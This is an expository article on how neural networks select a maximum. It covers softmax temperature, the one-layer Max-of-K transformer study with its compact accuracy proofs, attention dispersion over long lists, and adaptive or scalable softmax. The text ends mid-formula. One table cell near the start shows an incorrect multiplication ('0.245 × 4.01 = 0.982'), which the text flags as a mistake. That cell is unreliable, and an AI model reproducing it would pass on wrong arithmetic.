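# How Transformers and Recurrent Networks Select a Maximum: Argmax and Winner-Take-All Mechanisms

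## What it means for a network to select a maximum

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, with a few simple nonlinear functions in between. The constants in this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Many networks have to pick one of several options. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, a language model picks the next word, and a network that plays a puzzle game picks one of the available moves. In its simplest form, the task is to find the largest of a few numbers. An ordinary program can do this with a loop and an "if" statement, but a network has no "if" and must use arithmetic instead, which it can do in more than one way.

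The max of a list is its largest value, and the argmax is the position or identity of the item that has that value. A winner-take-all process leaves one item active and all its rivals silent or nearly so.

### One list, three jobs

Given the list [3, 7, 2, 5], a network might have to return either the largest value, 7, or that value's position, which is second in the list. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small networks to return the largest value in lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, includes a family with a task similar to finding the maximum's position. These networks output the position of the second-largest number, which is fourth in the example list.

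Or the network might have to pass on another property of the winning item. If the 3 and the 2 are red, the 7 is blue and the 5 is green, the answer is "blue". Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) used a task like this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority.

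The information a network must keep depends on what it has to return. To return the value, 7, it can keep only the largest value so far, without its position. To return the position, "second", it can discard the number once it has the position. To return the colour, "blue", it must keep each number linked to its colour until it has selected the maximum, because the value 7 alone doesn't identify the colour.

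All three are hard for a network for the same reason. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on only a fixed number of its inputs, however many there are. The max is sharp because it equals one input, while an average is not because every input contributes. Networks naturally compute weighted sums, which are much closer to an average than to a max.

### Softmax and the attention head

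The usual bridge between the two is softmax. The network gives each item a score, the number on which its selection depends, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight of item i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of item i, the sum runs over all the items, and T is the temperature. Suppose a network assigns the scores 3, 2 and 1 to the items 7, 5 and 3.

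| Item | Score | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 × 4.01 = 0.982 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.0003 |

The 7's weight at T = 0.25 is 0.982. The multiplication in that cell is a mistake and isn't part of the calculation.

The ratio between two items' weights depends only on the difference between their scores divided by the temperature T. The margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest, is 1 here, so the 7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of the 5 at T = 1 and about 55 times at T = 0.25. As T falls towards zero, all the weight goes to the item with the highest score, or is split equally among items tied for it.

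Veličković and colleagues note that softmax would properly be called "softargmax", because its weights approximate the position of the maximum, not its value. To get a value, a network multiplies each item's value by its weight and adds up the results. In the example, this gives 6.15 at T = 1 and 6.96 at T = 0.25, both below the maximum of 7.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, an attention head selects the maximum. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in the toy cases, whole numbers) and keeps a running vector for each position. The head computes a query at the position that needs information, and a key and a value at every position it can draw on. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. In GPT-type models,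 a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the answer is read from the last position, the only one with access to the whole list.

An attention head determines where to attend separately from what to copy. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the parts of the head that do this the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit sets how much one token attends to another. The OV circuit sets how attending to a token affects the logits, the scores that the network gives to its possible outputs. They show the separation with a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only model, saves its attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the softmax is the only place in such a model where items can compete.

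For our list, a QK circuit that gives larger numbers higher scores would serve all three jobs. The OV circuit would then raise the logit of "7", of "second" or of "blue", depending on the job. Since the model's answer is the output with the highest logit, the head doesn't need to put all its weight on the winner. It does need enough: with the scores above and T = 1, three 5s together outweigh a single 7, and a head that simply copies would answer 5. (Longer lists make this kind of crowding worse.)

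A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A recurrent network computes a new state at each step from the old one and, in many designs, from the next item of the input, using the same weights every time. It can read a list one number at a time, or take in the whole list at once and update its state until it stops changing.

### How items come to compete

The attention head above scores each item separately, and softmax then compares the scores. This takes little compute, since a list of n items needs only n scores, but a score can also depend on features unrelated to the item's rank. In the preprint *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained twenty networks on the priority-and-class task and found that each class added its own fixed offset to the score, between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. An item of priority 0.950 could outscore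 one of 0.953 because of its class. Training used sets of at most 16 items, which rarely contain two top items that close, so it did not remove the offsets. His networks also scored below the published results on the task, so they are better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common they are.

Pairwise comparison avoids this by working on the difference between two items' values. One ReLU unit is enough for a pair, because a + ReLU(b − a) is the larger of a and b. For example, 3 and 7 give 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 and 3 give 7 + 0 = 7. For a longer list, a network can count how many items are larger than each item. In [3, 7, 2, 5] the counts are 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the maximum is the item with a count of zero. Mohsenvand built a layer that works this way. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 6 for four items and more than 8 million for 4,096.

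A network with mutual inhibition selects the maximum over several steps. Each item has a unit, and each active unit lowers the activity of the others. For example, suppose four units start at 3, 7, 2 and 5. At every step, each unit loses a fifth of the summed activity of the others, and a ReLU stops anything going below zero. The activities are 0.2, 5, 0 and 2.6 after one step and 0, 4.44, 0 and 1.56 after two. After four steps only the second unit is active, which is the winner-take-all result. Its activity has fallen from 7 to about 3.99, so this network has found the position of the maximum but lost its value.

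### Why it matters whether a network compares

Picking the best of several internally scored options is one ingredient of search and planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the usual reference for the stronger notion of optimization, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. A system doesn't qualify just because its behaviour happens to maximise something. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

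A network that returns the largest of four numbers is far from an optimizer in this sense. The input contains its options, and their scores are more or less the numbers themselves. The network only has to select among them, which makes it useful for studying selection in isolation.

A network can also choose correctly by following a memorised rule. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer transformers trained on text as look-up tables of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier word and the present word together make some next word more likely. For example, "in" makes "mind" more likely if "keep" came earlier. These tables are crude, since a head that has stored both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. Such a model compares "mind" with "bay" only in the final softmax over the logits, which every language model has.

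Comparing the number of possible inputs with the number of weights can sometimes rule out pure memorisation. The task in Gross and colleagues' study has 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, while each model's matrices hold 8,320 weights by the dimensions they give. A full table of answers can't fit, yet the models reach an average accuracy of 99.92%, so they must use some regularity. The comparison doesn't identify that regularity, and it doesn't help at all in a task with only a few dozen possible inputs.

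As a working definition, a network has learned a comparison when its trained weights make the quantity that decides the selection depend on the items' relative values. That quantity may be an attention weight, a count of larger items or the activity of a unit. If [3, 7, 2, 5] becomes [3, 7, 2, 9], the 7 is unchanged, but the deciding quantity must now favour the 9. A stored rule that maps the first list to 7 doesn't determine the output for the second.

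Attention that scores each item separately barely meets this definition. Softmax compares scores in any transformer, trained or not, and training makes those scores rise with the items' values. A stricter definition would also be reasonable. Mohsenvand treats such scores as stand-ins for comparisons and places the comparison inside the layer. The looser definition is more useful here because it covers all the mechanisms and leaves open where in the network the comparison happens.

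Accuracy does not reliably show whether a network is comparing items, because a network can answer correctly from a memorised rule, or compare correctly and still answer wrongly. Mohsenvand trained one network that compared priorities inside the layer but counted the results softly, and it was right on 42% of sets of 4,096 items. When he read the same weights at zero temperature, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size he tested.

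### Ablation and patching

To find out which case holds, researchers intervene inside the network. Ablation replaces a part's activation, usually with zero or its average, to measure how much the output depends on that part. Gross and colleagues zeroed the component of the QK circuit that depends on the order of the list, and accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the order hardly affects where their models attend.

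Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. For example, one could run a network on [3, 7, 2, 9] and save its activations, then run it on [3, 7, 2, 5] with one saved activation patched in, and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 9. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a positive result shows only that the patched part deals with the difference between the two inputs. Patching a part from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while corrupting a part in a correct run tests whether the behaviour needs it.

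If two heads can each find the maximum, damaging one of them may change little. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup parts compensated for about 70% of the effect of a removed part. Changing the metric or the way of corrupting the input can also lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model are important, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

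## A one-layer transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained models with a single attention head each, so no backup head can hide the effect of an ablation. They call the task Max-of-K, where K is the length of the list (4 in the main set of models), and each of the 64 possible numbers is one token. The models also lack MLPs, the layers of simple nonlinear units that follow the attention layers in ordinary language models. Without MLPs, one can read most of the algorithm from the weights.

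### From four tokens to 64 logits

Given the list [21, 20, 10, 5], the model replaces each number with a learned vector of 32 entries and adds another learned vector for the number's place in the list. The attention head takes its query from the last position, where the 5 is, and divides each attention score by √32 (about 5.66) before the softmax. The model adds the head's output to the vector at the last position, and a final matrix turns the sum into 64 logits, one for each possible answer.

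Apart from the softmax, all of this is matrix multiplication. Gross and colleagues could therefore multiply the matrices together in advance, as Elhage and colleagues had done for other small transformers, to get tables whose rows and columns stand for the numbers themselves. One table, 64 by 64, gives the score of each attended number for each possible last number. Another shows how much attending to each number changes each of the 64 logits. A third gives the last number's effect on the logits through the direct path, which bypasses the head. Two small tables give the effects of position.

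Training took less than an hour on one processor. Each model trained on 384,000 random lists, about 2.3% of the possible ones, so nearly all the lists in the final test were new to it. The team repeated the training with 151 random seeds. The resulting models had a mean accuracy of 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, and their weight tables look much alike.

### Larger numbers get higher scores

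The score table has 4,096 entries, but it is nearly equal to one column of numbers multiplied by one row. A singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of such products, each with a singular value that measures its size. In the score table, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13.

The column has one entry for each possible last number, and all its entries are close to 0.124, roughly the 1/8 that 64 equal entries would have in a unit vector. So the scores hardly depend on the last number. The row has one entry for each number the head could attend to, and its entries increase over the whole range of numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the score rises by 1.236 when the attended number increases by one.

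If a row has length one and its 64 entries rise in equal steps centered on zero, each step is about 0.0068. Multiplying 7,800 by 0.124 and 0.0068, then dividing by 5.66, gives a step of about 1.16, not far from the measured step.

Softmax turns equal steps in the score into equal ratios of attention. Since e^1.236 is about 3.44, a token gets about 3.44 times the attention of the token for a number one smaller, and about 11.8 times that of the token for a number two smaller. The score rises by about 78 from 0 to 63, so in a list such as [63, 0, 0, 0] the zeros get almost no attention.

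The table of position's effects on the scores has entries with an average size of only 0.31, a quarter of one step, which is why the models do as well without the table.

### No weight compares two items

Each row of the score table stands for the last number in the list and each column for the attended number, so the weights themselves could have encoded "larger than". This would have happened if training had produced high scores wherever the attended number is larger than the last one and low scores elsewhere. A plot of that table would show a staircase along the diagonal.

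Qi and Zhong describe attention of this kind in small transformers that they trained to sort. Such a model writes the sorted list one number at a time. If the list has no repeated numbers and the model has just written t, its attention filters out everything in the list that isn't greater than t. The output step then gives the smallest remaining number the highest logit. The query's value is essential here, because the same 20 must pass the filter when t is 12 and fail it when t is 31. (The method breaks down when the list has duplicates.)

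In the Max-of-K models, the rows of the score table are nearly identical, so the picture shows vertical stripes that get brighter towards the larger numbers. Small differences between the rows make some last numbers slightly better than others at directing attention to the larger tokens. The score of the 21 in our list doesn't depend on the 20, and would be the same if the 20 were a 60. The softmax is the only step that combines their scores. A later section discusses whether this counts as a learned comparison.

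### The attended number becomes the answer

If the head attends to 21, it should raise the logit of 21 more than any other. So the largest entry in each row of the copying table (the OV circuit) should lie on the diagonal. Gross and colleagues found that it does for all numbers above about 6.6, a threshold that varies by about 1.2 between models. On average, an off-diagonal entry is 21.68 below the diagonal entry in its row.

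The head can't copy exactly, because everything it writes passes through a vector of 32 entries, and 64 numbers can't all have independent directions in 32 dimensions. The copying doesn't need to be exact, though, because each diagonal entry only has to be the largest in its row.

It fails to win for the smallest numbers, but this barely lowers the models' accuracy. The largest number is 6 or less in only 2,401 lists, about one in 7,000. Only about 55 of 384,000 random training lists would be of this kind, so the training data did almost nothing to correct those rows. An accuracy of 0.9992 means about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists, so the 2,401 lists can't explain most of the errors. Lists whose top two numbers are close together are the likelier source.

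The direct path's entries average about 2.5, which is small compared with 21.68. Whatever the last number is, the direct path slightly favours larger outputs, which is a sensible default because about half of all lists have a maximum of 54 or more. It also slightly favours the last number itself as the answer.

### Working through the example

Assume the average step of 1.236 and no effect of position, and consider a list containing 21, 20, 10 and 5. If the 21 has a share of 1 before normalization, the 20 has a share of 1/e^1.236 = 1/3.44, or 0.29. The 10 is eleven steps below the 21 and gets about one millionth, and the 5 gets even less. Dividing by the total of 1.29 gives attention weights of 0.775 for the 21 and 0.225 for the 20.

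The head therefore copies a mixture of about three quarters "21" and one quarter "20", in proportion to its attention. If each number raises its own logit above the other's by the average 21.68, the logit of 21, the correct answer, still ends up well ahead, by (0.775 − 0.225) × 21.68, or about 11.9.

Repeated runners-up are harder, because the weights of identical tokens add up.

| List | Weight on 21 | Total weight on the 20s | Lead of 21 over 20 in logits |
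|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 20, 10, 5 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 11.9 |
| 21, 20, 20, 5 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 5.7 |
| 21, 20, 20, 20 | 0.534 | 0.466 | 1.5 |
| 21, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.463 | 0.537 | −1.6 |

A single 21 narrowly outweighs three 20s, but four 20s would outweigh it. The model has only four positions, so it never receives the five-token list in the last row, and the average step is barely large enough for its worst case. If the step were below 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), three copies of the runner-up would win. The next section explains how the necessary margin grows with the length of the list.

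These calculations use averages, so a particular model can differ from them. The actual step varies from one number to the next, and the gap between neighbouring outputs in the copying table need not equal the overall average. In the third row of the table, the lead of 1.5 is smaller than a typical entry of the direct path, so that path, though treated as negligible, could determine the answer there.

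Only 252 of the possible lists consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it, and a training set of 384,000 lists would contain about six of them. About 94% of lists have no number exactly one below the maximum. In those lists, based on the average figures, the maximum gets at least 80% of the attention even if the other three numbers are all two below it. A list with two 21s is easier than a list with one, because attention to either 21 raises the same logit.

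### Proving how often the model is right

Researchers usually support an interpretation like this one with plots and ablations. Gross and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so they used the interpretation to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. Such a proof counts a list as correct only if the calculation guarantees that the model answers it correctly. A good understanding of the model should make the calculation short, and an accurate one should keep the bound close to the true accuracy.

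The brute-force proof consists of running the model on all 16.8 million lists and counting the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

A much shorter proof depends on the fact that the head scores each item by itself. Let sᵢ be the score of the item at position i. For some wrong answer t, let gᵢ be the amount by which copying item i raises the logit of t above the logit of the true maximum, plus the same difference along the direct path. The model prefers the true maximum to t exactly when

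Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) · gᵢ < 0

The softmax denominator has dropped out because it is positive and common to all the terms, leaving a sum with one term per item. If we hold the maximum and the last number fixed, each remaining item's term doesn't depend on the other remaining items.

In the list [21, 10, 5, 20], the maximum is 21 and the last number is 20, which leaves 10 and 5. Ignoring position, the sum for this list is the average of the sums for [21, 10, 10, 20] and [21, 5, 5, 20]. If both sums are negative, so is their average, and the mixed list needs no separate check. The proof therefore checks only lists made up of the maximum, the last number and at most one other number, which Gross and colleagues call pure sequences. The number of pure sequences grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, hence the name "cubic proof". For each one, the proof assumes the least favourable order of the tokens.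 It takes about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 0.953 on average across the 151 models.

The proof is short because the mechanism is simple. It scores each item without comparing it with the others, so the sum splits into separate terms, which the shortcut requires.

A proof that takes less than cubic time cannot check every combination of three numbers, so Gross and colleagues rely more on the interpretation. Because attention falls off quickly as numbers get smaller, they treat all numbers far enough below the maximum alike and assume the worst copying behaviour found among them. They count lists whose second-largest number is too close to the maximum as wrong. In some versions, they also replace the score table with its one dominant column and row, and bound the error with little computation. Their basic sub-cubic proof takes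 about 2^21 operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.702.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |

The sub-cubic proof's guarantee of 0.702 depends on a trick for finding the smallest possible value of f + g when both depend on the same token. Suppose that for token A, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11, and for token B, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 9 for either token. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because the calculation uses A for f and B for g. Moving the average of g for each token into f before minimising gives 10 − 1 = 9. Without this trick, the guarantee drops to 0.349.

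### What the lost accuracy measures

Brute force puts the models' accuracy at 0.9992. The lower bound from the short description is only 0.702 because it is calculated as if whatever the description leaves out of each model does as much harm as possible. The gap therefore measures how much the description leaves out.

Suppose that a proof has to allow for the worst effect of position by subtracting the average of 0.31 from the score of the 21 and adding it to the score of each 20. The margin shrinks from 1.236 to 0.616, and two 20s are then enough to outweigh the 21. The proof would no longer guarantee lists that the model answers correctly. Several small remainders of this kind, each assumed to point in the worst direction, add up to a large loss.

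The problem becomes severe when the remainders multiply. The score table is the product of several matrices, including the embedding, query and key matrices. Approximating the finished table by one column and one row causes little error. But approximating each matrix this way, and assuming the worst about how the errors combine, gives an error bound orders of magnitude above the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel.

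Some of the loss does come from incomplete understanding. They found no way to bound the copying table efficiently without multiplying it out in full, which they attribute partly to not knowing how the model copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions. The quality of the interpretation matters too. Among the sub-cubic proofs that use the one-column, one-row approximation, the guarantee tends to be better for models whose largest singular value dominates more strongly, though the best-fit line for the clearest such trend explains only about 41% of the variation between models.

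The approach also works for longer lists, but its guarantees are looser. For models trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the cubic proof guarantees accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes of computing. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about 2^148 operations. The true accuracies, estimated by sampling, are 99.90%, 99.88% and 99.5%, so the gap between guaranteed and true accuracy grows with list length.

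Another approach is to assume that the remainder behaves like random noise. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this at the Alignment Research Center to estimate the average probability that a model of the same type, trained on lists of ten numbers, gives the right answer. For each possible maximum, he worked out how the scores of the largest number and of the others are distributed, then carried these distributions through the softmax to the logits as if the quantities were independent. The estimate was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990.

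That agreement is weak evidence, since almost any sensible estimate for a nearly perfect model comes out near 1. In a better test, on 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every weight, the estimate was too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Wu also used only lists of ten different numbers, which excludes cases like our example, where repeated runners-up draw so much attention that the model nearly fails to pick 21. With the average step of the Max-of-4 models, the maximum of a list without repeats gets at least 71% of the attention, however many smaller numbers there are. His estimate takes about three seconds but guarantees nothing, whereas the bounds of Gross and colleagues are true of their models even where they are loose.

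### Later versions of the puzzle

Finding a maximum has become a standard exercise for people learning to reverse-engineer networks. Thaker (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers*, trained a small transformer on lists of varying length and analysed its attention patterns. Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, set the task as a public challenge, *Max of List* (2026), with a deadline of 30 April 2026. The challenge is part of the lab's monthly series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, and comes with downloadable weights for two attention-only models, both trained to 100% accuracy.

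The easier model reads the digits 0 to 9, one token each. It has one attention layer with four heads, whereas the Max-of-K models have one head, so the work could be spread among the four. *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention*, an unsigned partial solution, reports each head's attention from the answer position on 10,000 sampled lists. Head 3 (the last, counting from zero) gave its highest weight among the numbers to a largest digit on every list, and put 0.99 of its attention there on average. Head 1 attended only to special tokens that aren't numbers. Heads 0 and 2 divided their attention between numbers and special tokens.

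An average attention of 0.99 is higher than the Max-of-K models would reach on such lists. Lists of five digits often contain a number one below the maximum, and a step of 3.44 would leave that number a sizeable share of the attention. The scores of Head 3 must therefore rise more steeply from digit to digit. This is plausible with only ten values to tell apart, but it has not been measured. The write-up also leaves open whether Head 3 copies the digit it attends to. It explains how to compute the head's copying table and what a diagonal would mean, but leaves the measurement as a next step. Attention alone doesn't establish that Head 3 produces the answer, because a head can attend to the maximum and write something of little use to the logits. Ablating the head, or patching it between lists, would test whether it produces the answer.

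The harder model reads numbers from 0 to 99 as two tokens, a tens digit and a ones digit, and has two attention layers. Bau Lab tells solvers that the two digits need to be combined, and the Max-of-K analysis shows why one layer would struggle to do this. In a single attention layer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the list. Given the numbers 39, 41 and 18, a head could find the tens digit of the answer by attending to the largest tens digit, 4. For the ones digit, the same method picks the 9 of 39 instead of the correct 1, because the score of that 9 can't depend on the 3 beside it.

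A two-layer model can solve this problem simply. A first-layer head can copy each tens digit to the position of the ones digit that follows it. The second layer's keys then contain both digits, so the attention score can increase with the value of the whole number, as in a Max-of-K model with 100 values. Training may have found a different solution, such as a second layer that settles the tens digit first and then attends only to numbers that share it. That would require a query that carries the chosen tens digit and a score that depends on whether the key's tens digit matches it, which is closer to the filter in the sorting models than to the flat rows of Max-of-K.

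## Softmax attention when the list grows

The small margin of the Max-of-K models is enough because their lists have only four items. Each additional item takes some attention away from the maximum, so a margin that works for four items can fail for four thousand. The required margin can be calculated for a list of any length.

### The margin law

Let s₁ be the highest score in a list of n items, m the margin and T the temperature. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(s₁/T) gives the winner's weight:

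w₁ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−(s₁ − sₖ)/T))

The sum runs over the n − 1 rivals. Each rival scores at least m below the winner, so no term in the sum is larger than exp(−m/T), and therefore

w₁ ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−m/T))

Since 1/(1 + x) is never less than 1 − x, the winner loses at most (n − 1) · exp(−m/T) of the weight. To keep this loss below a chosen share δ, it is enough that

m/T ≥ ln((n − 1)/δ)

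| Items in the list | m/T to keep 90% | m/T to keep 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.40 | 5.70 |
| 16 | 5.01 | 7.31 |
| 1,024 | 9.23 | 11.54 |
| 4,096 | 10.62 | 12.92 |
| 131,072 | 14.09 | 16.39 |

The required margin grows by about 0.69 each time the list doubles in length, so a head that works on 16 items needs only about twice the margin to work as well on 4,096.

The law is slightly stricter than necessary. In the worst case, where all the rivals are tied at m below the winner, the exact condition is m/T ≥ ln((n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ). For four items and δ = 1/2, this gives ln 3, or 1.10. In Max-of-K, three copies of the runner-up outweigh the maximum when the step is smaller than this.

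Most lists dilute the winner's weight less than the worst case does, because items that score far below the maximum get almost no weight. A longer list therefore lowers the winner's weight mainly when it adds items that score close to the maximum. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) describes the same dilution in language models, where many nearly tied tokens each get a weight roughly inversely proportional to their number.

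### Why bounded scores must disperse

The margin sets a floor under the winner's weight. The spread S, the difference between the highest and the lowest score in the list, sets a ceiling on it. The winner does best when all its rivals are at the bottom of the range, and even then

w₁ ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−S/T))

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, derives this ceiling to show that the largest softmax weight goes to zero as the list grows. That conclusion requires the spread to stay bounded, which Veličković and colleagues make the condition of their dispersion lemma. If all scores lie within a fixed range of width S, then the weight of every item, including the winner, lies between

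(1/n) · exp(−S/T) and (1/n) · exp(S/T)

The upper bound comes from setting the item's own score in the numerator to the top of the range and all n scores in the denominator to the bottom. The lower bound comes from doing the reverse. Since S and T don't change with n, every weight shrinks like 1/n.

The scores in a transformer could grow with the length of the input, in which case the lemma would not apply. Veličković and colleagues rule this out for a model with a finite vocabulary, continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention. The finitely many input vectors fit inside a bounded region. A continuous feedforward layer maps that region to another bounded region, and an attention head outputs weighted averages, which stay within the bounds of the vectors being averaged. So at every layer the queries, the keys and their dot products stay within limits that don't depend on the length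 of the input, and every head that attends over the whole input must eventually disperse as the input grows.

Dispersion can cause errors on a list with one large number, a, and n − 1 copies of a smaller number, b. Once the weight on a is too small for the computer's number format to represent, a single-head model computes the same output for this list as for a list of only b's. The two lists have different maxima, so the model must get at least one of them wrong.

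Depth can make dispersion worse. If a transformer has no residual connections (the paths that carry each position's vector past a layer unchanged) and every position can attend to the whole list, one fully dispersed layer gives every position the same average vector, and later layers can't tell the positions apart. Ordinary transformers have residual connections, so dispersion in one layer doesn't force it in the next, though it may hasten it.

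### How sharp a real head can be

The length at which trouble starts depends on the spread, so the lemma alone doesn't determine it. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma language models by feeding them a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the smaller model, the spread averaged 5.69 across attention heads, with a standard deviation of 2.05 and a range of 2.28 to 14.78.

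Taking T = 1 and 4,000 tokens, the ceiling gives the most weight that one token could receive:

| Spread in Gemma 2B | Value | Highest possible weight on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2.28 | 0.24% |
| Average | 5.69 | 6.9% |
| One standard deviation above average | 7.74 | 36% |
| Largest | 14.78 | 99.8% |

At the average spread, a head can't come close to selecting a single token out of 4,000, even if the other 3,999 all have the lowest possible score. At the largest spread, 14.78, it can select one almost perfectly, and it could keep half its weight on one token until the list reached about 2.6 million tokens (e^14.78). In Gemma 7B the largest spread was 32.74, which raises that length to more than 100 trillion tokens. Attention is certain to disperse as the list grows without bound, but for the sharpest heads this happens only at lengths far beyond any input in use.

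These ceilings assume the most favourable scores, so the real weights are probably lower. A head with a small spread isn't necessarily failing, since many useful heads gather information from many tokens, and processing a code file doesn't require finding a maximum. Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in sequences of increasing length, and the attention in its first layer became less concentrated as the sequences grew.

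### Large weights make attention sharp

A head can widen its spread only by producing larger scores. It computes its queries and keys by multiplying vectors by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K. If σ_Q and σ_K are the largest singular values of these matrices (the most that each can stretch a vector), y is the vector behind the query and xᵢ the vector behind each key, then Veličković and colleagues show that

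S ≤ 2 · σ_Q · σ_K · ‖y‖ · maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖

Transformers usually normalise the vectors y and xᵢ before attention, which limits their length, so sharp attention has to come from the matrices. In the team's single-head network, the spread and this bound rose together during training, even though training penalised large weights.

By the margin law, the entries of Q and K need to grow only modestly as the list gets longer. Keeping 90% of the attention on the winner when the list grows from 16 items to 4,096 means multiplying the margin by 10.62/5.01, or about 2.1. Making every entry of Q and K about 46% larger would do this.

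Training on short lists does little to produce that change. Once the winner has nearly all the attention weight, pushing the rivals' scores further down hardly reduces the training error, so the gradient (the signal used to adjust the network's weights) almost vanishes. Veličković and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the small spreads in Gemma, along with noise in the training data, which discourages extreme confidence. They also warn that large network weights encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to get the highest score, and sharper attention would then make the error worse.

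### Finding the maximum among thousands of items

Veličković and colleagues trained a network on their priority-and-class task to measure the effect when a task needs a single winner. A small two-layer network processes each item, one attention head combines the results, and another two-layer network predicts the class. Each of the 100,000 training steps used 128 sets of the same size, chosen at random from 5 to 16 items. They then tested the network on larger sets without further training and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

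| Items in the set | Accuracy | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

There are ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. At 16,384 items the network is barely better than that.

This decline is steeper than the margin law alone implies, because the margin shrinks too. The priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the top ones lie closer together when there are more items. The average gap between the two highest is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096.

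Suppose a network's score rises by 100 as the priority goes from 0 to 1. With 16 items, the runner-up typically scores 5.9 below the winner and gets about 1/360 of the winner's weight. With 4,096 evenly spaced items, neighbours differ by only 0.024, about 41 items lie within one unit of the top, and the winner's weight is about 2.4%. The output is then a weighted average over dozens of items, and the classes of all but the winner are unrelated to the right answer. To give the winner as much weight with 4,096 items as with 16, the network's scores would have to rise about 240 times as steeply.

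Adaptive temperature is the team's attempt to sharpen the attention without retraining. It first runs softmax at T = 1 and measures the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one item has all the weight and increases as the weight spreads. If the entropy is above 0.5, the method calculates a lower temperature from it and runs softmax again. The team got the formula for this temperature by fitting a curve to examples in which the maximum did not get the highest score. For each example, they tried temperatures up to 10 and kept the one that gave the maximum the most weight. They left out examples in which the maximum got the highest score, because the best temperature for those is always zero.

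The gains were small but statistically significant, at 3.9 percentage points for 1,024 items and 2.3 for 4,096. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

Adaptive temperature helped more when a model could learn to use it. When Gemma 2B was fine-tuned on text versions of thirty textbook algorithms, using adaptive temperature in every head during training and testing gave better results than ordinary softmax on nearly all of them. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees. Switching it on only after training didn't work, since the numbers in these texts often take up several tokens and a head that concentrates on one token can miss the rest.

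### Lowering the temperature as the list grows

Under the margin law, the required margin grows with ln n, so a more direct remedy is to make the scores grow with ln n too. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax multiplies every score by s · ln n before applying softmax, where each head learns its own s. This is the same as setting the temperature to 1/(s · ln n).

Substituting this temperature into the margin law gives

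m ≥ (1/s) · (1 + ln(1/δ)/ln n)

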